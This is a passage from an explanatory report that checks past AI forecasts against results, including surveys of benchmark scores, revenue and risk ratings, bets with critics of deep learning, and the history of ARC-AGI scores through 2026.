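| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters by a wider margin. If the outcomes had been independent, they would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But the outcomes were not independent, so the four questions count as perhaps one or two pieces of evidence.

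The experts may also have done better on AI because they were more optimistic about technology in general. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Expecting faster progress than the superforecasters did helped the experts on AI and hurt them on climate technology. Across all questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

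As described earlier, individual participants failed to beat the no-change and trend baselines, but that comparison pools all 38 questions. AI scores were changing fast, so the pooled result is weak evidence of how well a trend line would have predicted them.

Figures known in the summer of 2022 allow a rough check of trend extrapolation. On MATH, the uncorrected trend that Steinhardt calculated was 15.5 points too high for June 2023. On MMLU, continuing the past rate of improvement gives about 82% by the same date, more than 4 points below GPT-4's score. The tournament's forecasters were too low on both benchmarks. The Olympiad had no yearly series of AI scores to extend, and a no-change forecast would have been "no."

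### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, mostly through X and the site's newsletter. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. About 73% had some experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents probably expected faster short-term progress than almost any other group, so their accuracy doesn't show how well forecasters in general were doing.

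| Question for the end of 2025 | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking-contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
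| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the main national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |
| OpenAI rates a model's cybersecurity risk medium or higher | low | 60% likely | yes |
| OpenAI rates its autonomy risk medium or higher | low | 65% likely | yes |
| OpenAI rates its biological, chemical and nuclear risk high | medium | 30% likely | yes, but disputed |
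| OpenAI rates its persuasion risk high | medium | 40% likely | no result, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The median beat a no-change forecast on all five benchmarks. It was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, but partly by luck, because errors in earlier and later forecasts offset each other. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that o3 had passed that median before the forecast year began. The median of forecasts made afterwards was about 10 points too high. Respondents may also have relied too much on OpenAI's figure, since Epoch AI's own tests of o3 gave a best score of about 18.7%.

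A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On RE-Bench, those who forecast scores between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement, and the result fell in that range. Those who forecast higher scores tended to argue that reasoning models suit such tasks and that developers would optimise for them. Some forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the seven tasks' theoretical maximums, apparently without checking the maximum. The result is a little uncertain because it comes from tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks.

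Respondents underestimated progress on Cybench by 20 percentage points. Many did not extend the trend and only remarked that the tasks were hard. Others expected companies not to publish high scores because those might suggest that their models were dangerous. The survey also gave respondents a starting score of 35%, which was too low. AI Digest later learned that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

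On OSWorld, the more cautious respondents argued that the tasks required visual skills, which language models tend to lack. That was a reasonable claim about the models but a poor guide to the benchmark, because a model can do many of the tasks without the graphical interface, which few people knew at the time. The more optimistic respondents saw the tasks as engineering problems that could be solved with time and money. The maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of the tasks rely on live web data, so scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

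### SWE-bench Verified and its ceiling

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark of the five on which the median forecast was clearly too high. It contains 500 problems from real Python projects, which human annotators had checked for errors. Respondents argued that reasoning models were good at this kind of work, that companies tuned their models for the test, and that scores usually saturate quickly once they start to rise steeply. Epoch AI's reviewer agreed with all three arguments and was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. He doubted that flawed problems explained the gap, since separate analyses had found errors in 5% to 10% of them.

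Later evidence makes flawed problems a more likely explanation. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and had not memorised any answers would therefore score at most about 84%. Respondents who expected saturation arguably judged the models' ability correctly but overestimated the highest achievable score. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so memorised answers may have raised scores.

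The survey's rules also affect how good the forecast looks. AI Digest did not count o3's score of 71.7%, because OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts and a working engineer usually can't check a fix against the hidden tests. The best eligible score in December 2024 was 62%. The median forecast has a skill of 0.62 relative to a forecast that the score would stay at 62%, which is between the values calculated earlier for starting scores of 55% and 71.7%.

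### Intervals, risk ratings and revenue

Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and between 111 and 149 people gave valid ones for each question. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, close to the intended 80%. The share ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. For revenue it was only 58%, so respondents were much too confident in those forecasts.

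Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later. Their accuracy scores were slightly lower, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.39).

The accuracy of the forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings depends on whether one disputed question is counted. AI Digest had planned to leave the question on biological, chemical and nuclear risk unresolved because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. Epoch AI counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 appeared to meet the old standard. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26 with that question included, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, and 0.14 without it.

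A model could meet the old standard either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training, which may explain the low forecast. Many respondents argued that models would have difficulty developing truly new threats, and Epoch AI's reviewer thinks they were right. They were wrong about how much models could help people with little training.

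The forecasts for revenue were further off than those for any other quantity. Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue times twelve) with the year's total, but Epoch AI found little sign of this in the 33 written explanations. The starting figure was also out of date, since it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the combined figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would give at most $19.2 billion even from the corrected figure, but it grew 4.8-fold.

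A trend line fitted to the companies' own revenue histories would have done better than the median forecast of $16 billion. AI Digest lists OpenAI's annualised revenue as $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024. At that growth rate, it would reach about $18 billion by December 2025. Anthropic grew from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and at that rate would reach about $6 billion a year later. The total of roughly $24 billion is still too low, but much closer. Respondents who said they were extrapolating apparently assumed revenue would double or triple each year, without checking that rate against these figures.

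They instead overestimated the change in public opinion. The median respondent expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem to more than quadruple. It rose by about half, so a forecast of no change would have had less than a fifth of the median forecast's error. Some respondents with the highest forecasts argued that job losses and safety fears would alarm the public, but these did not alarm it much within the year.

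### Judging a test by how hard it looks

Test authors and subject experts often estimate how long a benchmark will stay difficult for AI. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in November 2024, consists of several hundred original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. Each has an answer that a computer can check, and the chance of guessing it is supposed to be under 1%. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, said at the time that he expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years.

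By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%. This doesn't clearly refute Tao, because about a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model could score 40% without solving any of the remaining quarter, which are at research level. In July 2025 Epoch AI added a harder tier, Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5%. The 2026 results on this tier are much harder to reconcile with Tao's expectation. GPT-6 Astra, which led on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026 according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, scored 97.6% on a corrected version. Less than two years after Tao's remark, it solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

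People who judged the difficulty of FrontierMath also overestimated how fast scores would rise. In May 2025 the Epoch AI reviewer expected the best score to be well above 50% by the end of the year, because he thought models could soon do most graduate-level problems, which would put the score near 75%. He later concluded that the three difficulty levels did not match what models could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. He also thought he had read too much into o3's result.

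Errors in the benchmark make these forecasts harder to judge. On Metaculus, 293 people forecast whether an AI would pass 85% on FrontierMath before 2026, and the question resolved as no. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* listed a probable 10% error rate in the problems as one reason for doubt. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some errors may not have affected the answers, but if enough did, no model could have passed 85% in 2025 by solving the problems correctly.

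Humanity's Last Exam, which introduced a set of difficult academic questions in early 2025, expressed less confidence than Tao that its test would last. It said models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of the year. MMLU had just become too easy. The new test kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, which partly explains the low first scores.

Forecasters on Metaculus expected about the same in autumn 2025. Their median for the best score before 2026 was 51.9%, with a range from 40.1% to 62.5%, according to the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022). The leading models had started below 10%, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that they gained 30 points in a single year, which puts them at around 40%. So 50% was probably somewhat too high, at least for models without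 web search or other tools. Still, the developers had called 50% only plausible, and their estimate was a better guide than the low first scores.

Overestimates are common outside formal surveys. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that checks past forecasts, found that most of the predictions it evaluated about 2025 overestimated progress. It warns of a selection effect, since people who make notable short-range predictions tend to expect impressive results soon. Surveys reduce this problem by asking everyone the same questions, though AI Digest's respondents chose whether to take part.

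### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's forecasts include task lengths and dates for general AI, as the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports, but the clearest early test of its forecasts concerned a coding benchmark.

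Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

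The panel clearly underestimated how soon a model would reach 33%, but the size of the miss is uncertain because the problem set was so small. A reader pointed out that it had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the median expert's 14% amounts to about two. When the institute asked the question, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. A score of 33% on 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 points, so it is weak evidence of how much better the model was. The benchmark's problems also change regularly, and the question counts the best score on any set, so a lucky result on one small set is enough to settle it.

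The panel also seems to have underestimated progress on FrontierMath. In its early waves, 23% of experts predicted that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030. Epoch AI declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

In another wave, the panel forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which measures AI systems' forecasting accuracy against a baseline that superforecasters set in 2024. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Superforecasters had been more pessimistic than experts about AI in 2022 but were the most optimistic group on this question.

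Trend extrapolation gave an earlier date. According to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Individual commentators had disagreed much more widely. The forecaster Nate Silver expected that AI would need 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

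In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, meaning that their results were statistically indistinguishable (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, a forecaster who had said a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people, now thinks they are close. Good Judgment, which supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients and so has a commercial interest in the answer, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* argues that ForecastBench has a fundamental flaw that a new round of human forecasts would not fix. The company also says it hasn't found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, though it concedes that its sample is small.

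Metaculus runs a separate contest between AI systems and professional forecasters. In summer 2026 the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Parity also falls short of the panel's forecast that AI would do better than the human baseline. On present evidence the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 looks too late, but nobody has yet shown that it was.

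The Metaculus results also show that extrapolating from a short series can mislead. The AI team's score against the professionals was −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, then −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in the following quarters. A forecaster who extended those four results would have expected the gap to keep widening, but by spring 2026 the score was −1.25. Unlike ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with a fixed human baseline, each Metaculus contest uses new questions and new human forecasts, so its results can change a good deal for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

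### Whether forecasters have improved

None of the results above compares the accuracy of the same people at two dates, so none measures improvement directly. The expert panel repeated one of its first questions, about AI's effect on society by 2040, but nobody can score those answers yet. AI Digest's respondents were much closer on benchmarks in 2025 than the tournament's participants had been, but they forecast only a year ahead and included many people who followed AI closely. The expert panel answered its coding question a year after AI Digest's survey, and its answer proved too low within weeks. If forecasters in general had learned from the earlier surprises, the panel should have been harder to surprise. The groups' accuracy probably differed more because of who took part and which benchmarks they forecast than because of learning.

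There is some evidence that trend lines helped the respondents who used them. Those who relied on past rates did well on RE-Bench, and those who ignored the trend on Cybench forecast scores that were too low. This evidence comes from the minority of respondents who wrote down their reasons, so it is suggestive at best. Respondents who used trends could still choose a poor rate, as the revenue forecasts show. New benchmarks such as FrontierMath had hardly any trend to use, and respondents seem to have added a guess to the latest score.

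AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran a similar survey for 2026. It again covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. If its respondents resemble those of the previous year, the results will show whether forecasters raised their revenue forecasts after missing by almost half, and whether they lowered their expectations of public concern.

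## Claims that deep learning could not do a task

People who answer forecasting surveys usually give numbers, while critics of deep learning have more often predicted, based on how the method works, that it will fail outright at some task. Marcus's view that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly is the best-known source of such predictions, but other researchers have made them for other reasons. Both critics and enthusiasts tend to misremember these claims, so the original wording matters.

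Each claim below has a date and a stated reason. Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, considered what a computer would need to understand a funny photograph. Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Chollet (2017) wrote about software in *The limitations of deep learning*, on the blog of Keras, his programming library. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that text alone cannot teach a machine meaning. Marcus published his "wall" essay in Nautilus in March 2022. Three months later, a reader called Vitor made a bet with the blogger Scott Alexander, who reports the outcome in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* on Astral Codex Ten. The later claims come from Yann LeCun, then Meta's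 chief AI scientist, from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University and from a team at Apple.

In the table, "false" means a system did the task in a way the critic had ruled out. "Overtaken" means the critic was right about the method named, but developers later succeeded by changing it. "Standing" means systems still fail as described, and "unscorable" means there is no agreed way to check the claim as worded. Some claims need two verdicts because the critic combined a concrete prediction with a broader theory.

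| Who and when | Claim | Mechanism cited | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levesque, 2011 | Working out what certain pronouns refer to takes common sense | Word statistics are not enough | Language models passed 90% in 2019 | False |
| Karpathy, 2012 | Computers are very far from understanding a funny photograph and may need a body | Pixels hold little of the knowledge required | A model explained a visual joke in 2023 | Distance unscorable, need for a body probably false |
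| Chollet, 2017 | No amount of data will let a deep learning model turn a product description into a codebase | Networks learn only smooth mappings | AI agents now write working codebases | False |
| Chollet, 2019 | No existing technique seems able to approach ARC | Every puzzle is new and has few examples | Large jump in December 2024 | Overtaken |
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | A model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, or arithmetic | Text lacks the link between words and the world | Models learned arithmetic | Arithmetic false, meaning unscorable |
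| Marcus, March 2022 | Scaling is faltering on reasoning and truthfulness | Predicting words is not comprehension | Reasoning improved with new methods, fabrication persisted | Reasoning overtaken, truthfulness standing |
| Vitor, June 2022 | Image models will not follow detailed prompts by June 2025 | They lack an internal model of the world | All five prompts succeeded | False |
| LeCun, 2023 | Long answers almost surely go wrong, and only a major redesign can fix this | Errors compound with each token | Models solve problems with very long chains of thought | False |
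| Kambhampati's group, 2023–2024 | Language models cannot plan by themselves | They retrieve approximate matches and do not search | Reasoning models solved most of the basic test | Overtaken |
| Apple team, 2025 | Reasoning models collapse beyond a certain complexity | They do not reason in a general way | Some puzzles were impossible, and others yielded to new methods | Partly false, partly overtaken |

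### Pictures, pronouns and meaning

The photograph Karpathy discussed shows President Obama pressing his foot on a scale while a colleague weighs himself. To find it funny, a viewer has to work out that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, that Obama's foot raises the reading, that the man on the scale cannot see the foot, and that the onlookers are laughing at the confusion he is about to feel. Karpathy doubted that more data and better training tricks would be enough for a computer to understand such a scene. He thought it might also need a body and years of experience of the world.

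Yang, Li and colleagues reported in *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023) that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, explained a joke told through pictures. GPT-4V had no body, so at least this much understanding did not require one. Testing a current model on Karpathy's photograph would prove little, because his explanation has been online since 2012 and has probably entered the training data. His phrase "very, very far" is vague enough to mean either eleven years or fifty.

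Levesque's test was much more precise. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence ending in "small". "It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Levesque excluded sentences that a program could solve by noticing which words often occur together, so a program would seem to need some knowledge of objects and containers.

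The best of six programs at a 2016 contest scored 58%, not much better than chance. In 2018, systems built on Google's language model BERT did no better than always giving the most common answer. Kocijan's team reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November. A forecaster who extended the scores from 2016 to 2018 would have missed the jump, as the designers did.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Marcus and two of the test's designers, accept that AI systems have largely passed the test but deny that passing it demonstrates common sense. They credit Douglas Hofstadter with warning Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks to pass without solving the problem of understanding. They also list flaws in the test, including the finding that simple word associations were enough for 37 of the 273 sentences. This can explain only a small part of the result,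 because even if the best system got all 37 that way, it still got about 89% of the rest right. Elazar and colleagues raise a stronger objection. They found that performance dropped significantly when they corrected for lax scoring, remaining shortcuts and leakage from the training data.

Hofstadter was right that a system could pass without general common sense. But he expected it to use narrow techniques for this one kind of sentence, and the systems that passed were general language models with some extra training on similar sentences. That difference mattered for forecasting because the same models were also improving on many other tests.

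Bender and Koller's claim is harder to check because it depends on a definition. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by using it. Text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a model trained to predict text cannot learn the relation. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers on separate islands, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and then impersonates one of them. The octopus can manage small talk but fails when the other person is fleeing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 a similar question, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

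They wrote that such a system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", without saying how sensitive. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) finds that the octopus test has severe drawbacks similar to those of Turing's original test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) continues the philosophical dispute by considering whether a text-only model could represent the world through internal structures that correspond to it. Developers now train most leading models on images and human feedback as well as text, so the original claim does not cover those models.

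According to Guerzhoy's *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), Bender and Koller predicted in an appendix to their 2020 paper that a pure language model could not learn arithmetic. GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in May 2020, two months before the conference where they presented the paper, could already add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Guerzhoy thinks Bender and Koller underestimated inductive biases, the built-in tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Many rules fit a finite list of sums, but a method that favours simple rules may settle on addition.

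### Software from a description

Chollet wrote in May 2017 that a deep learning model could not learn to read a new product description and write the software, even if a developer trained it on millions of descriptions with matching source code. He wrote that anything requiring reasoning, including programming and long-term planning, was out of reach for deep learning models "no matter how much data you throw at ...". He argued that each layer of a network applies a smooth geometric transformation, so the whole network can learn only a smooth mapping, and only where the training examples are dense. He thought such a mapping could not represent most programs.

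In 2021 Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that their model Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt. Each problem asked for a function, only a few lines long, from a short description. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of a model wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build the Linux operating system. Compilers suit this kind of work unusually well because they have detailed specifications and many existing tests, and Carlini's compiler still relied on an older one for some steps.

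Chollet's claim that programming was out of reach altogether is false, since Codex solved some programming problems on its first attempt, without running its code and revising it. The claim could still be true of a model that has to write a large codebase in one go. Coding agents instead write some code, run it, read the error messages and try again, and this change of method accounts for much of the progress since 2021.

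Chollet also said in December 2017, as quoted by Marcus, that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech. He did not name a measure of progress, so people could confirm the claim by choosing a nearly saturated benchmark or refute it by choosing a harder one.

### A three-year bet on pictures

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could produce the right objects but often combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most of these problems. Vitor replied that they showed DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence.

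They bet $100 on five prompts, with ten images for each. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, the best model got every detail right in at least one image for three of the five. The scores show how much the answer depended on the judge:

| Date | Model | Prompts judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 of 5 by Alexander, 1 of 5 by outside evaluators |
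| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 by Alexander, 4 of 5 by another user |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 |

The outside evaluators worked at Surge AI, which labels data for AI developers. The score of 4 out of 5 comes from the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*.

Vitor was wrong that passing the prompts required general intelligence, unless one thinks that GPT-4o had it. But passing them took two and a half to three years, not the "few months" Alexander predicted, and other optimists were also too early. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), the community forecast was 90%, and the question resolved as no. Surge AI's evaluators did better. After judging in January 2024 that DALL-E 3 had failed, they remained confident that a model would win by 2025.

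Surge AI describes Alexander's argument as the scaling hypothesis, the view that bigger but otherwise similar models will fix most errors. The result is weak evidence for that hypothesis because the architecture changed along with the size. DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model, which gradually turns noise into a picture, while OpenAI describes GPT-4o's image generator as part of the language model itself.

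Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, concedes the specifics of the bet but denies that AI has mastered compositionality, the ability to build and understand wholes in terms of their parts. Alexander himself reports that GPT-4o failed a longer prompt about a fox with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. In April 2026 Willison posted a picture by a newer OpenAI model that showed a horse riding an astronaut, who was riding a pelican on a bicycle. This is a single example, and nobody has said how many parts a prompt must have for success to count as mastery.

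### Errors that compound

LeCun gave his argument in slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Let e be the probability that a new token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which is about 0.7% when e = 0.001 and n = 5,000. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

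The algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent. With these numbers, an answer contains five errors on average. Suppose a model makes twenty errors on each of the quarter of problems it does not understand and none on the rest. The average is still five, yet 75% of the answers are correct. Real models probably fall between independent errors and this extreme. They tend to solve some problems on nearly every attempt and fail others nearly every time, which suggests that their errors cluster. But *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right and did much worse on longer ones, roughly as LeCun's formula would suggest for a calculation in which every step matters.

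The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from an error. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave some evidence for this. Models often committed themselves to a wrong yes or no and then invented facts to support it. Yet GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false statements as wrong when it was shown them separately, so it could detect errors that it had not corrected while answering.

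Reinforcement learning changed this. In its January 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek described an early version that began to stop and re-examine earlier steps, although nobody had trained it on examples of doing so. If a model goes wrong with probability e at each token and gets back on track with probability r, its probability of being on track in a long answer settles at r/(r + e). With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, that is 91%, so LeCun's conclusion fails even for a model that takes a hundred tokens on average to recover from a mistake. These models still write one token at a time, so LeCun was wrong that a major redesign was needed, unless a new stage of training counts as one.

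### Planning tests and puzzles

Kambhampati's group tested models on Blocksworld, a classic exercise in planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues reported that GPT-4 produced workable plans in an average of only about 12% of cases across several such domains. Kambhampati argued that a language model cannot be doing the search that planning requires, because it spends a fixed amount of computation on each token however hard the problem is. He expected it instead to retrieve something similar to plans it had seen. The group tested this by replacing the names of the blocks and actions with unrelated words, which removes the familiar text but leaves the problem the same for a planner.

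In September 2024 the group tested OpenAI's o1-preview in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, against 62.6% for the best earlier model. With the names disguised, it solved 52.8%, where earlier models had managed about 5% at most. It solved only about 24% of problems that needed at least 20 steps. To its credit, the group itself ran the test that made its claim out of date. The premise of a fixed amount of computation also fails for a model that uses a chain of thought, because it can write more tokens for a harder problem. Corrêa and colleagues later reported in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that GPT-5 was competitive with a leading conventional planner on standard tasks, although disguising the names still lowered its score.

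Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a similar argument about reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). They tested the models on four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones, even when the researchers gave them the algorithm.

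Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he later called partly a joke. He pointed out that a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, too many to fit in the longest answer the models could write. He also noted that Apple's river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of travellers in a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, confirmed the second objection and found that models easily solved large river crossings that do have solutions. It only partly supported the first, because models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which takes only 255 moves, even when they could answer in stages.

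*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) avoided these failures in another way. It split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves, had a small language model propose each move several times, and chose among the answers by vote. If each answer is wrong 1% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The result supports LeCun's point that small errors matter over long tasks, but it also shows that engineers can reduce them without a new kind of model. The Apple team was right that the models of the time could not reliably carry out a long procedure on their own, but only some of its evidence shows that they could not reason.

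### ARC-AGI

In the 2019 paper that introduced ARC, later called ARC-AGI-1, Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach it. Results over the next five years supported him. The winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. At that rate of 1.25 points a year, a language model would have needed more than 50 years to reach 75%.

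OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% in December 2024, in a test by ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run contests on the puzzles. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles, which were intended for that use, but this meant the format was not new to it. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough, but noted that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles and predicted that it would score under 30% on the next version.

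The test is hard to reconcile with LeCun's formula. In the cheaper setting, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle and used about 55,000 tokens per attempt. If e were 0.001 and the model never recovered from an error, an attempt would succeed about once in 10²⁴ tries. For three-quarters of attempts to succeed without any recovery, e would have to be about 1 in 200,000. Choosing among six attempts makes the comparison less exact, but it cannot explain a difference that large.

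ARC Prize has released two harder versions since then. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of the first version, but its rules are harder to find by brute-force search. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, and a system must work out the rules and the goal by playing.

| Version | Best early score by a leading model | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0%, GPT-3, 2020 | 5%, GPT-4o, 2024; 75.7%, o3, December 2024; 98%, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 |
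| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | under 3%, o3 as released, April 2025 | 31%, Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025; 77%, Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 30.2%, Claude Opus 5, July 2026; 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

Chollet's prediction for o3 on the second version was right by a wide margin. But leading models passed 60% faster on each new version, taking about five years on the first, less than a year on the second and under six months on the third. Initial scores were low partly because ARC Prize designs each version around what current systems cannot do. These initial scores were a poor guide to scores a year later.

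The September result also shows how much a score can depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported 62.7% with the standard software it uses to compare all models, and 99.9% with a version that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working context. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published that month, The Next Web objected to treating the higher figure as a property of the model. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% figure to compare Astra with other models, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

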